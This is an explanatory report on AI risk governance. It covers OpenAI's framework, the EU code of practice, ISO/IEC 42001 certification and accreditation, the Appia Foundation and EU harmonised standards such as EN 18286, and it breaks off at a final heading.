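OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company manages severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI says its approach is "informed by" several standards and laws, including ISO 42001 and NIST's framework. This is a weak claim, since a company can be informed by a standard without meeting its requirements. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about information security, citing certification to ISO 27001. The document does not mention ISO/IEC 23894 or ISO/IEC 42005, although they deal more directly with its subject.

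OpenAI also defines risk in terms of harm. Its "systemic risks" include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The framework covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

In most of these areas, OpenAI sets tiers according to what a model can do. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches the second tier if it helps novices create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the necessary equipment.

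OpenAI treats its test results as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because better techniques may later reveal more. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, the company commits not to deploy the model without further measures.

Developers can add thresholds and evaluations like these to a management system. But the framework gives no figure for an acceptable probability of disaster, and the final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It wrote the framework mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, which probably influenced the contents more than ISO/IEC 42001 did.

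### What the EU's code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, summarise what developers that sign it must do:

- describe scenarios for each systemic risk, and estimate its probability and severity;
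- carry out model evaluations that are at least state of the art;
- define risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk;
- withhold, restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, then add safeguards and assess it again;
- give several independent evaluators free access to the model;
- send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

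ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an organisation to run model evaluations of this kind, withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, or send its risk criteria to a regulator. Developers still choose their own tiers and criteria under the code, so two of them could set different limits for the same danger. But the AI Office can compare those limits and question a loose one, whereas the retailer might never share its €100,000 limit outside the company.

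The code is also more specific about who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that a developer must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires clear responsibilities but does not prescribe these four.

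## Certification: what a certificate shows

A company can itself declare that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. If its customers want more assurance, it can pay an independent firm to audit its management system and issue a certificate. The certificate is fairly good evidence that qualified auditors examined a sample of the company's work and that the company has corrected any serious failures they found. It is much weaker evidence about any particular AI product, and it may not cover the product a customer is buying.

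### Who checks the auditors

A certification body carries out the audit. The companies it audits pay it, so buyers need some reason to trust its judgement. An accreditation body provides one by checking that certification bodies are competent and independent. Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, has accredited Bureau Veritas to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

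People often confuse certification with accreditation. Certification bodies certify companies, and accreditation bodies accredit certification bodies. A software firm that advertises itself as "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001" is using the wrong term.

A certification body can also issue certificates without accreditation. BSI, which is Britain's national standards body and also sells certification, announced its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2024, a month after it certified its first client under the standard, KPMG Australia. This doesn't mean the audit was flawed, but a buyer should check whether an accreditation body had approved the certifier for that standard when the certificate was issued.

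Accreditation bodies then check one another:

| Who checks | Whom they check | Against which standard |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body, such as Bureau Veritas | The company | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation body, such as Accredia | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| A team from other accreditation bodies | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran this last layer. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered the certification of management systems, among other things, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both on 1 January 2026 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*, 2026). It runs one Multilateral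 Recognition Arrangement, under which each member accepts the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own (Global ACI, 2026). An Indian buyer can therefore rely on an Italian supplier's ISO 9001 certificate without paying for another audit.

The change of name has caused some confusion over logos. In April 2026, Global ACI's members paused introducing its new mark because countries were registering it at different speeds, which could have put some certification bodies at a disadvantage. *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark*, a notice from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, says certification bodies can keep using the IAF and ILAC marks in the meantime, so an old logo on a 2026 certificate is no reason for suspicion.

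More importantly, the arrangement does not seem to cover ISO/IEC 42001 yet. *The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*, an article by the auditor-training company deGRANDSON, lists nine management standards that the arrangement covered in April 2026. They include ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 but not the AI standard. According to the article, accreditation for other standards has no international recognition, even when the same accreditation body grants it. If the list is right, the Indian buyer can still accept an Italian certificate for AI management, but no international agreement supports that choice.

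This may just be the usual delay. The arrangement adds standards one at a time, and IAF (2025) reported that members agreed only in December 2024 to add ISO 37001, an anti-bribery standard published in 2016.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for those certifying AI management systems. It was published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), after the first certification bodies had begun work. The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) used the final draft to assess certifiers (SAC, *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*). Certificates from 2024 and early 2025 may therefore come from audits under less specific rules than those in force now.

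The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, gives much of the text of both standards clause by clause.

*Auditor competence.* Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university degree;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a minimum of one year's work connected with AI;
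- at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management audits;
- experience from at least ten days of auditing, or three full management system audits, in the past five years.

The audit team as a whole must also understand machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment, and know all 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. It must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

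One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for questioning the engineers of a leading AI developer. A certification body can send technical experts to advise the auditors, and probably should when auditing such a developer. A team leader normally needs experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three audits of information security management are accepted instead, so a person could lead an AI audit without having taken part in one before.

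Certification bodies that finish audits faster can charge less, so they compete partly on time. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this by setting a method, with worked examples, for calculating the minimum audit time from the client's scope. The certification body can divide this time among its auditors but cannot reduce the total. It must schedule extra time when it has to evaluate the correction of a nonconformity.

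*Independence.* A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment", or outsource the certification audit. Auditors can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions.

The general rules require a certificate to give the client's name and sites, the dates, and the activities, products and services in scope. For AI, it must also identify the version of the statement of applicability (the client's list of controls) on which the certification body based its decision. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

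### An audit from application to renewal

Suppose the CV-screening company now wants a certificate. It applies to an accredited certification body, describes the scope it wants and discloses any consultants who helped it. The certification body works out the audit time and chooses a team that includes someone who knows about language models and recruitment.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the AI policy, risk assessment, impact assessment and statement of applicability to check whether the documented management system is coherent and whether the company is ready for stage 2. They notice that the statement specifies 30 days' notice of any change to the supplier's language model, while the contract requires 14. They warn the company that this could count as a nonconformity in stage 2, and the company renegotiates the contract before then.

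A company that wants to keep some material secret, such as source code or raw data, has to say so before the audit. The certification body then decides whether it can carry out the audit without that material. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the company grants access.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents say. They interview engineers and managers, watch work in progress and examine records. They can't examine everything, so they take a sample. NABCB's checklist requires auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces "an element of uncertainty".

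That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the company made 100 changes to its software during the year and skipped the career-break test for five of them. If the auditors pick ten changes at random, the probability that they miss all five is:

*(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 58%*

With a sample of 30, it drops to about 16%. Good auditors don't choose purely at random, and would probably look first at the month when the supplier replaced the model. But a small sample can show no failures even when there are several.

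Suppose they do find one change without a test. They record a nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence. If it looks like an isolated lapse, it is minor. If nobody ran the test all year, it is major, because the company can't then rely on its management system to catch unfair results. The difference matters for the certificate:

- For a minor nonconformity, the certification body can grant the certificate once it has accepted the company's plan for correcting the problem.
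- For a major one, it must first verify that the correction worked. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.

A company can receive a certificate while it still has known minor failures to correct. The people who decide on the certificate must be different from those who did the audit.

The auditors would not record the software's 84% ratio on career breaks as a failure, because it is within the company's own limit. They also would not rule on whether the software breaks discrimination law, since a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The audit is also separate from the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for some systems.

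A certificate normally lasts three years:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | The certification body grants the certificate |
| Within 12 months | First surveillance audit |
| Second year | Second surveillance audit |
| Third year, before expiry | Recertification audit of the whole system |

A surveillance audit can leave out parts of the system, but it always covers internal audits, complaints, changes, and the correction of earlier nonconformities. The certification body can suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. Suspensions usually last no more than six months, and a company that doesn't fix the problem in time loses all or part of its certification.

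A year can pass between visits, and a company's supplier may replace its model twice in that time. Certified companies must report major changes to their management system without delay, as well as changes in ownership, key staff and scope. The listed examples do not include a new language model, and a company could argue that its management system has not changed. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI, which gives it grounds to visit more often but does not set a frequency.

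Outsiders see little of the certification process. With rare exceptions, the certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. The audit report stays confidential unless the certified company agrees to release it. An applicant rejected by the company can complain to the certification body, which must then consider how well the company's management system is working and can visit at short notice.

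### What a narrow scope leaves out

An organisation chooses which of its activities to certify, and the short scope statement on the certificate is easy to overlook. Suppose a bank buys a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours and builds its own model to decide who gets a loan. It could seek certification for the chatbot alone. The certificate would name the bank and ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer might reasonably but wrongly conclude that an auditor had looked at how the bank manages its lending model.

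ISO/IEC 42006 places some limits on this. The scope must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the client's risk assessment must cover its connections to outside services. The CV-screening company could not, for instance, leave the supplier's language model out of its risk assessment. But a company can still leave an entire AI system out of the scope.

A certificate may cover only some of a company's AI services. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited certificate covering four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It did not cover AWS's many other AI services, such as Amazon Rekognition, which analyses images. Bedrock also gives customers access to models that other companies developed. The certificate covers how AWS manages the service, so it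 is not evidence of how those companies trained or tested their models.

A careful buyer would compare the scope with the exact service in the contract, then ask for the version of the statement of applicability named on the certificate. The seller can refuse to share this list of controls, but a buyer who relies on the advertised certificate without seeing the list has to take a lot on trust.

### How many certificates there are

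No reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates seems to exist. The usual source is the ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates by standard and country. The accreditation bodies' database has survey data only up to 2024 (IAF CertSearch, *ISO Survey*). A summary by the certification body GlobalSTD (2025) gives totals for 16 standards in the 2024 survey, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. Even a complete count for 2024 would have been small, because accredited certification was just starting.

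AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unofficial guide, lists Anthropic as a certificate holder from January 2025, followed by IBM Granite, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. It does not give the certificates' scopes, so the list does not show which activities the auditors examined. Granite is a family of language models, so its certificate presumably covers how IBM manages their development, not the models themselves. The guide also calls Anthropic's certificate the first of its kind, although AWS and KPMG Australia already had theirs in November 2024.

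AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Outsiders can't read the audit report, so they can't tell whether the result reflects excellent management or an undemanding audit.

### Does certification change what organisations do?

For AI, there is almost no evidence either way. *LAAF* searched five databases for research on accountability in applications of language models, found 4,512 records and included 122 studies. It concluded that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. The two empirical studies of ISO/IEC 42001 adoption that *CORTEX* cites report gains mainly for the adopting organisations. Another work it cites, by Biroğul, is more relevant because it deals with how adoption can improve an organisation's ethical governance of AI.

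Older management standards have a longer record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that did had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek a certificate.

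The environmental standard ISO 14001 is a closer parallel, because it is supposed to protect people outside the company. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the study accounted for past emissions, past compliance and facilities' choice of whether to join. ISO 14001, like the AI standard, sets no limit on the harm itself, so the result is evidence that a management standard can reduce harm without such a limit.

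Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, reported less encouraging results. He studied nine certified organisations closely and found that adoption was largely ceremonial, meaning that they had adopted the standard mostly to show outsiders that they conformed and had integrated it poorly into daily work. Organisations can therefore pass audits without changing much, though nine cases are too few to show how common this is. This finding is compatible with an average improvement across thousands of facilities, since that average can include many that only did the paperwork.

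An experiment in India suggests that auditors may miss this partly because the firms they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The usual auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

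AI certification has the same conflict of interest, because companies choose and pay their ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. Accreditation and the ban on consulting reduce the danger, but the company still pays the auditor. False or lenient findings may also be harder to catch in AI, because a second auditor of a management system would mostly be repeating a judgement, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. The motive for ceremonial adoption carries over too, since a company that wants a certificate only because a customer demands one has little reason to do more than the audit requires.

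The reduction in emissions is harder to extend to AI. US factories have to report many toxic releases to a public register, and regulators can fine them. An AI company usually has no comparable figure to reduce. Nobody publishes the number of applicants that recruitment software wrongly rejects, so neither managers nor researchers can easily tell whether certification has reduced it. A company can also replace an AI model in an afternoon, while a factory's equipment may stay the same for years. The best guess from the older evidence is that certification will help organisations that already want to manage their AI well and do little for those that mainly want the certificate.

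### The Appia Foundation

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do not give buyers an agreed way to check a particular AI system. The Appia Foundation is an industry attempt to provide one. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation best known for supporting open-source software, launched it on 17 June 2026 and hosts it (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia's 13 initial members are the technology companies Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Arm; the industrial and telecoms firms Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson; the payments company Mastercard; the insurer Armilla AI; and Nemko and Naaia, which work on assessing AI systems.

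Nemko Digital (2026), part of a testing and certification group, compares AI with electrical goods. An electrical product carries a safety mark because someone tested it against published criteria, and a buyer in another country understands the result. Laws and standards describe what organisations should do about AI, but there are few shared criteria for showing that a particular system complies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls this gap a "missing trust layer".

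Appia plans to fill the gap with free, public specifications in two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" will cover what a system or its supplier has to do, building on ISO/IEC and other standards. "Assessment Enablement" will cover how an assessor checks that they have done it. For the CV-screening software, the first layer might require the company to test for unfair differences between groups of applicants, and the second might specify the test data, the calculation and the records an assessor should see. Nemko Digital said detailed specifications were planned for August 2026.

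The specifications are modular, so each company demonstrates only what relates to its own part of a system. A company can then reuse evidence from its suppliers, which Appia calls "evidence pass-through". If the developer of the language model has shown that it meets the security testing criteria, the CV-screening company doesn't have to repeat that work. The company would still have to run its own career-break test, because the developer knows nothing about its prompts or scoring rules. Reuse could avoid a lot of duplicated work, but only if the evidence matches the version in use. After the supplier replaced its model in May, any evidence about the old model would no longer have been a reliable guide to the new one.

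Meeting the specifications will not amount to legal compliance. Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain* describes conformity as "a technical result, not a legal status". The foundation has also left open whether it will run its own certification schemes or leave that to others.

One objection is that companies will be writing the tests for their own products. Appia's members write the specifications, in working groups open to all members. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop AI models, and many other members build AI into their products. These companies benefit from criteria that their products already meet, and perhaps from paperwork that a smaller competitor would struggle to afford. The criteria could favour members even if everyone acts in good faith, because engineers tend to propose the tests they already run, and a difficult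 test that no member has tried may never be proposed.

Appia's defenders can point to its neutral host and mixed membership. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework*, a news article, concedes that a large vendor acting alone would probably have produced a self-interested framework, but argues that the Linux Foundation lets rivals work together without any one controlling the outcome. Some members also want strict criteria. An insurer such as Armilla AI loses money if a system passes an easy test and then fails, and companies such as Mastercard and Siemens buy AI as well as build it. The foundation plans an advisory board with members from universities, government and civil society.

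This addresses the concern that one company will dominate, but not that the members share interests which the public doesn't, since rivals can all prefer a cheap test. The 13 members include no consumer group, trade union or organisation of people affected by AI decisions, and the working groups can ignore an advisory board's advice. ISO committees have a similar imbalance, but at least national bodies vote on the text. Some Appia specifications may later go through that process, which would give outsiders a formal chance to object.

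Industry involvement is hard to avoid because the companies that build these systems have much of the knowledge of how to test them. Appia could make its criteria more credible by publishing drafts along with the objections to them, and by giving the advisory board the power to send a specification back. The criteria would also be more credible if some members' own products failed the first version.

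## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not settle whether a company complies with the law, and neither would meeting Appia's specifications. In the EU, following a harmonised standard comes much closer. The European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity. In October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first standard cited under the AI Act.

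### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product law has set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Hiring software is one example. Its provider, usually the company that develops it, must make it suitably accurate, but the Act does not specify how to measure accuracy.

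The process starts with a formal request. The European Commission made its first request for AI standards (M/593) in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and issued an amended version (M/613) in 2025. The Commission lists ten areas the standards should cover: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

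JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, as they do in ISO. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the unit of the AI Office that supervises how the Act works in practice. They explain the law and point out problems but do not write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in the level of detail of the requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

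After CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission assesses it against a checklist. The standard should be consistent with EU law and should not offer its own interpretation of it. It should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This last criterion suits a standard on accuracy better than one on quality management, but the AI Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system.

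If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard, but not its text, in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. A member state or the European Parliament can object later, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A provider therefore needs to read the entry in the Official Journal as well as the standard.

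EN 18286 has been through every step. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives the dates of its adoption and legal effect.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Drafting and public enquiry | JTC 21 and national standards bodies | Enquiry from late 2025 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |
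| Legal effect | Providers may rely on it | From 14 October 2026 |

The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to the Spanish news report *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from Ingenieros.es. No other standard had been cited under the AI Act at that point. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was among those still missing.

### What a company gains from the presumption

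Suppose an authority questions whether the CV-screening company's software keeps adequate logs. If the Commission had cited a standard on logging and the company had followed it, the company could show records of its compliance, and the authority would have to prove that the software breaks the law anyway. Without such a standard, the company would have to convince the authority that its own method is good enough. Both routes are legal, but the second costs more and is less predictable, especially for a small company without specialist lawyers.

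The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Following EN 18286 supports the company's claim to have a proper quality management system, but not a claim that its software is accurate or treats applicants fairly. Other standards will have to cover those requirements. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, whatever standards the company follows.

The legal effect of EN 18286 is also less clear than its publicity suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. But Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements for high-risk systems, which the European Commission's 2025 request identifies as Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in a separate section on the duties of providers. A 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for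 that section, but in a passage about new standards that would serve the AI Act and other product laws together. If a company follows a cited standard, an authority is unlikely to call its quality system inadequate, but the legal question is arguably still open.

Harmonised standards matter more for some physical products, because certain EU product laws let manufacturers that follow them assess their own products instead of using an outside body. Under the amended AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also followed standards covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them, or can't because they don't exist yet, has to pay an outside body to assess its product.

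### Common specifications, the fallback

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, for example one that does not sufficiently address fundamental rights, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. Following a common specification gives a provider the same presumption of conformity. Providers that choose another solution must justify that it is at least equivalent, which puts more pressure on them than a harmonised standard does.

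The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications for AI, although the standards were already late. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. In *Common Specifications*, the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) also wants to limit them to well-defined exceptional cases, and asks for better safeguards on how the Commission drafts them. This request is sensible because having officials write the rules alone would remove the private committee from the process, and could also exclude the consumer groups and engineers who sit on it.

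### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the presumption

The 2026 European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, although the "EN" in front of its number can make it look like one. European adoption does not replace the Commission's assessment or a citation in the Official Journal.

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but rejected it. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's objectives, while the Act starts from harm to people. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

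| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Whose risks | Risks to the organisation's objectives, with a separate assessment of effects on people | Risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Which AI systems | The organisation draws the boundary | The AI Act determines which systems are high-risk |
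| Which obligations | The organisation identifies the laws that apply to it and sets its own risk criteria | The duties in Article 17, such as testing, data management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting |
| What evidence | Audit results, risk records and a statement of applicability | Written procedures and records that show how the provider meets each duty, for authorities to inspect |
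| Legal effect in the EU | No presumption | Cited in the Official Journal since October 2026 |

The difference matters in cases like the CV-screening company's, whose new language model began to mark down applicants with career breaks. ISO/IEC 42001 required the company to correct the fault. Under the AI Act, it would also have to decide whether the fault was a "serious incident". The term includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and mothers take many career breaks, so the fault could amount to sex discrimination. If it did, the company would normally have 15 days to report it to an authority. A quality system for Article 17 needs a procedure for deciding whether a fault is a serious incident.

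The two differ less on the company's 80% limit for its career-break test than the table suggests. The AI Act does not set a number either. It requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, taking people's rights into account. The company could no longer justify 80% by its business objectives, but EN 18286 would not set a different figure. Any numerical test would have to come from the standards on risk, data or accuracy.

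A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse its training records, internal audits and document control. It would then need to check every duty in Article 17 separately and fill the gaps. The 2026 amendment allows smaller companies to meet parts of the duty in a simplified way, but all providers must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires.

### Late standards, and a later law

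The first request asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, and none was ready. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments.
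- If a draft passed the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. They would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The second measure saves time but reduces the influence of anyone outside the committee. Normally, a good comment from a consumer group at the enquiry stage may improve the text. When the vote is skipped, a comment on a draft that passes changes nothing until a later edition, and companies could meanwhile rely on the first one. CEN and CENELEC call the measures temporary and say that they consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. ANEC, the consumer body among those groups, accepts in *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that timely standards are important but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

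The delay also changed the law itself. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, as having made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, and postponed the rules:

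| Type of high-risk AI | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety laws, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission first proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC explained in its December 2025 newsletter. Fixed dates seem the better choice because companies can plan for them and the pace of a private committee does not determine when people get their legal rights. But if the standards are late again, the rules will start without them.

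EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to citation. If the remaining standards were ready at the end of 2026 and took equally long, companies would have them by the end of March 2027, eight months before the first deadline. Eight months may be too short for a company that then has to redesign its tests and rebuild its records. Any standard that needs another round of corrections will leave even less time.

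Postponement has a drawback too, because a job applicant whom faulty software rejects in early 2027 will not have the protections that the original law promised for August 2026. Providers could have complied without standards, as the Act allows, and large companies could probably have afforded to. The argument for waiting is much stronger for small companies.

### Private committees and public rights

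Critics object that the EU has handed questions about fundamental rights to private organisations that draft standards in private and sell them. The objection is serious because a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction that a harmonised standard is part of EU law.

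The lending example from the discussion of fairness shows how a technical choice can become a question of rights. The bank's model satisfied one fairness measure and failed another. If a harmonised standard required banks to test only for the first, which includes equal approval rates among people who would repay, this bank would pass and could invoke the presumption. The committee would in effect have decided which kind of unfairness the law permits. It could avoid that by letting each bank choose its own measure, but the Commission's checklist discourages standards that leave such choices open.

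*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer federation BEUC, recommends that the EU bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. Such a ban would work for the choice between fairness measures, which legislators could make themselves. It is harder to apply to the rest of the subject, because a test for whether software recognises dark and light skin equally well is both a technical matter and a protection against discrimination.

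#### Who writes the drafts

Outsiders cannot find out whom the experts in JTC 21 work for. The committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. In August 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. That answer covered only what the Commission formally holds, and several of its officials have logins to the platform, where they may be able to read other documents.

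The European Commission's earlier answer, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), cites a code of conduct that includes transparency and that participants hear about at the start of each meeting. Under the same code, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes.

The Commission denies that industry dominates. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence, because it counts people rather than the hours they can spend on the work, and some of the independents may be consultants with industry clients. The Commission also argues that companies have to be closely involved because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users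 of the standards.

Public-interest groups also have a significant role. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, Small Business Standards €1.65 million, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover their work on all standards, from toys to lifts to AI.

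#### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions, so the inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision, not the conduct of CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, give access to minutes and working documents, and make consultants declare their clients.

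The Commission refused the last of these on two grounds. It argued that the court rulings on access to standards do not apply to a draft, which has no legal effect until it is cited, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not ready to accept that the first point settled the matter. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, she notes that the Court has ruled only on finished standards and has not decided whether the public interest also justifies releasing minutes and lists of participants.

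Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and a meaningful review of the substance of standards before it approves them, and notes efforts to involve civil society. But Anjinho made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. The headline of the news item published two days later, European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), does not mention that the Ombudsman found no maladministration.

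The finding is fair but incomplete. The Commission does check the text, and a dozen officials review the drafts and send every one back with problems. But a reviewer sees the wording the experts chose and may not learn which stricter wording they rejected, or who opposed it. Publishing the experts' affiliations would help with that. Protecting commercial interests is a weak reason to withhold them, because a list of employers contains no copyrighted text. Some experts might speak less freely if outsiders knew whom they worked for, but that risk seems acceptable for people who help write rules with legal effects.

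#### Who can read the result

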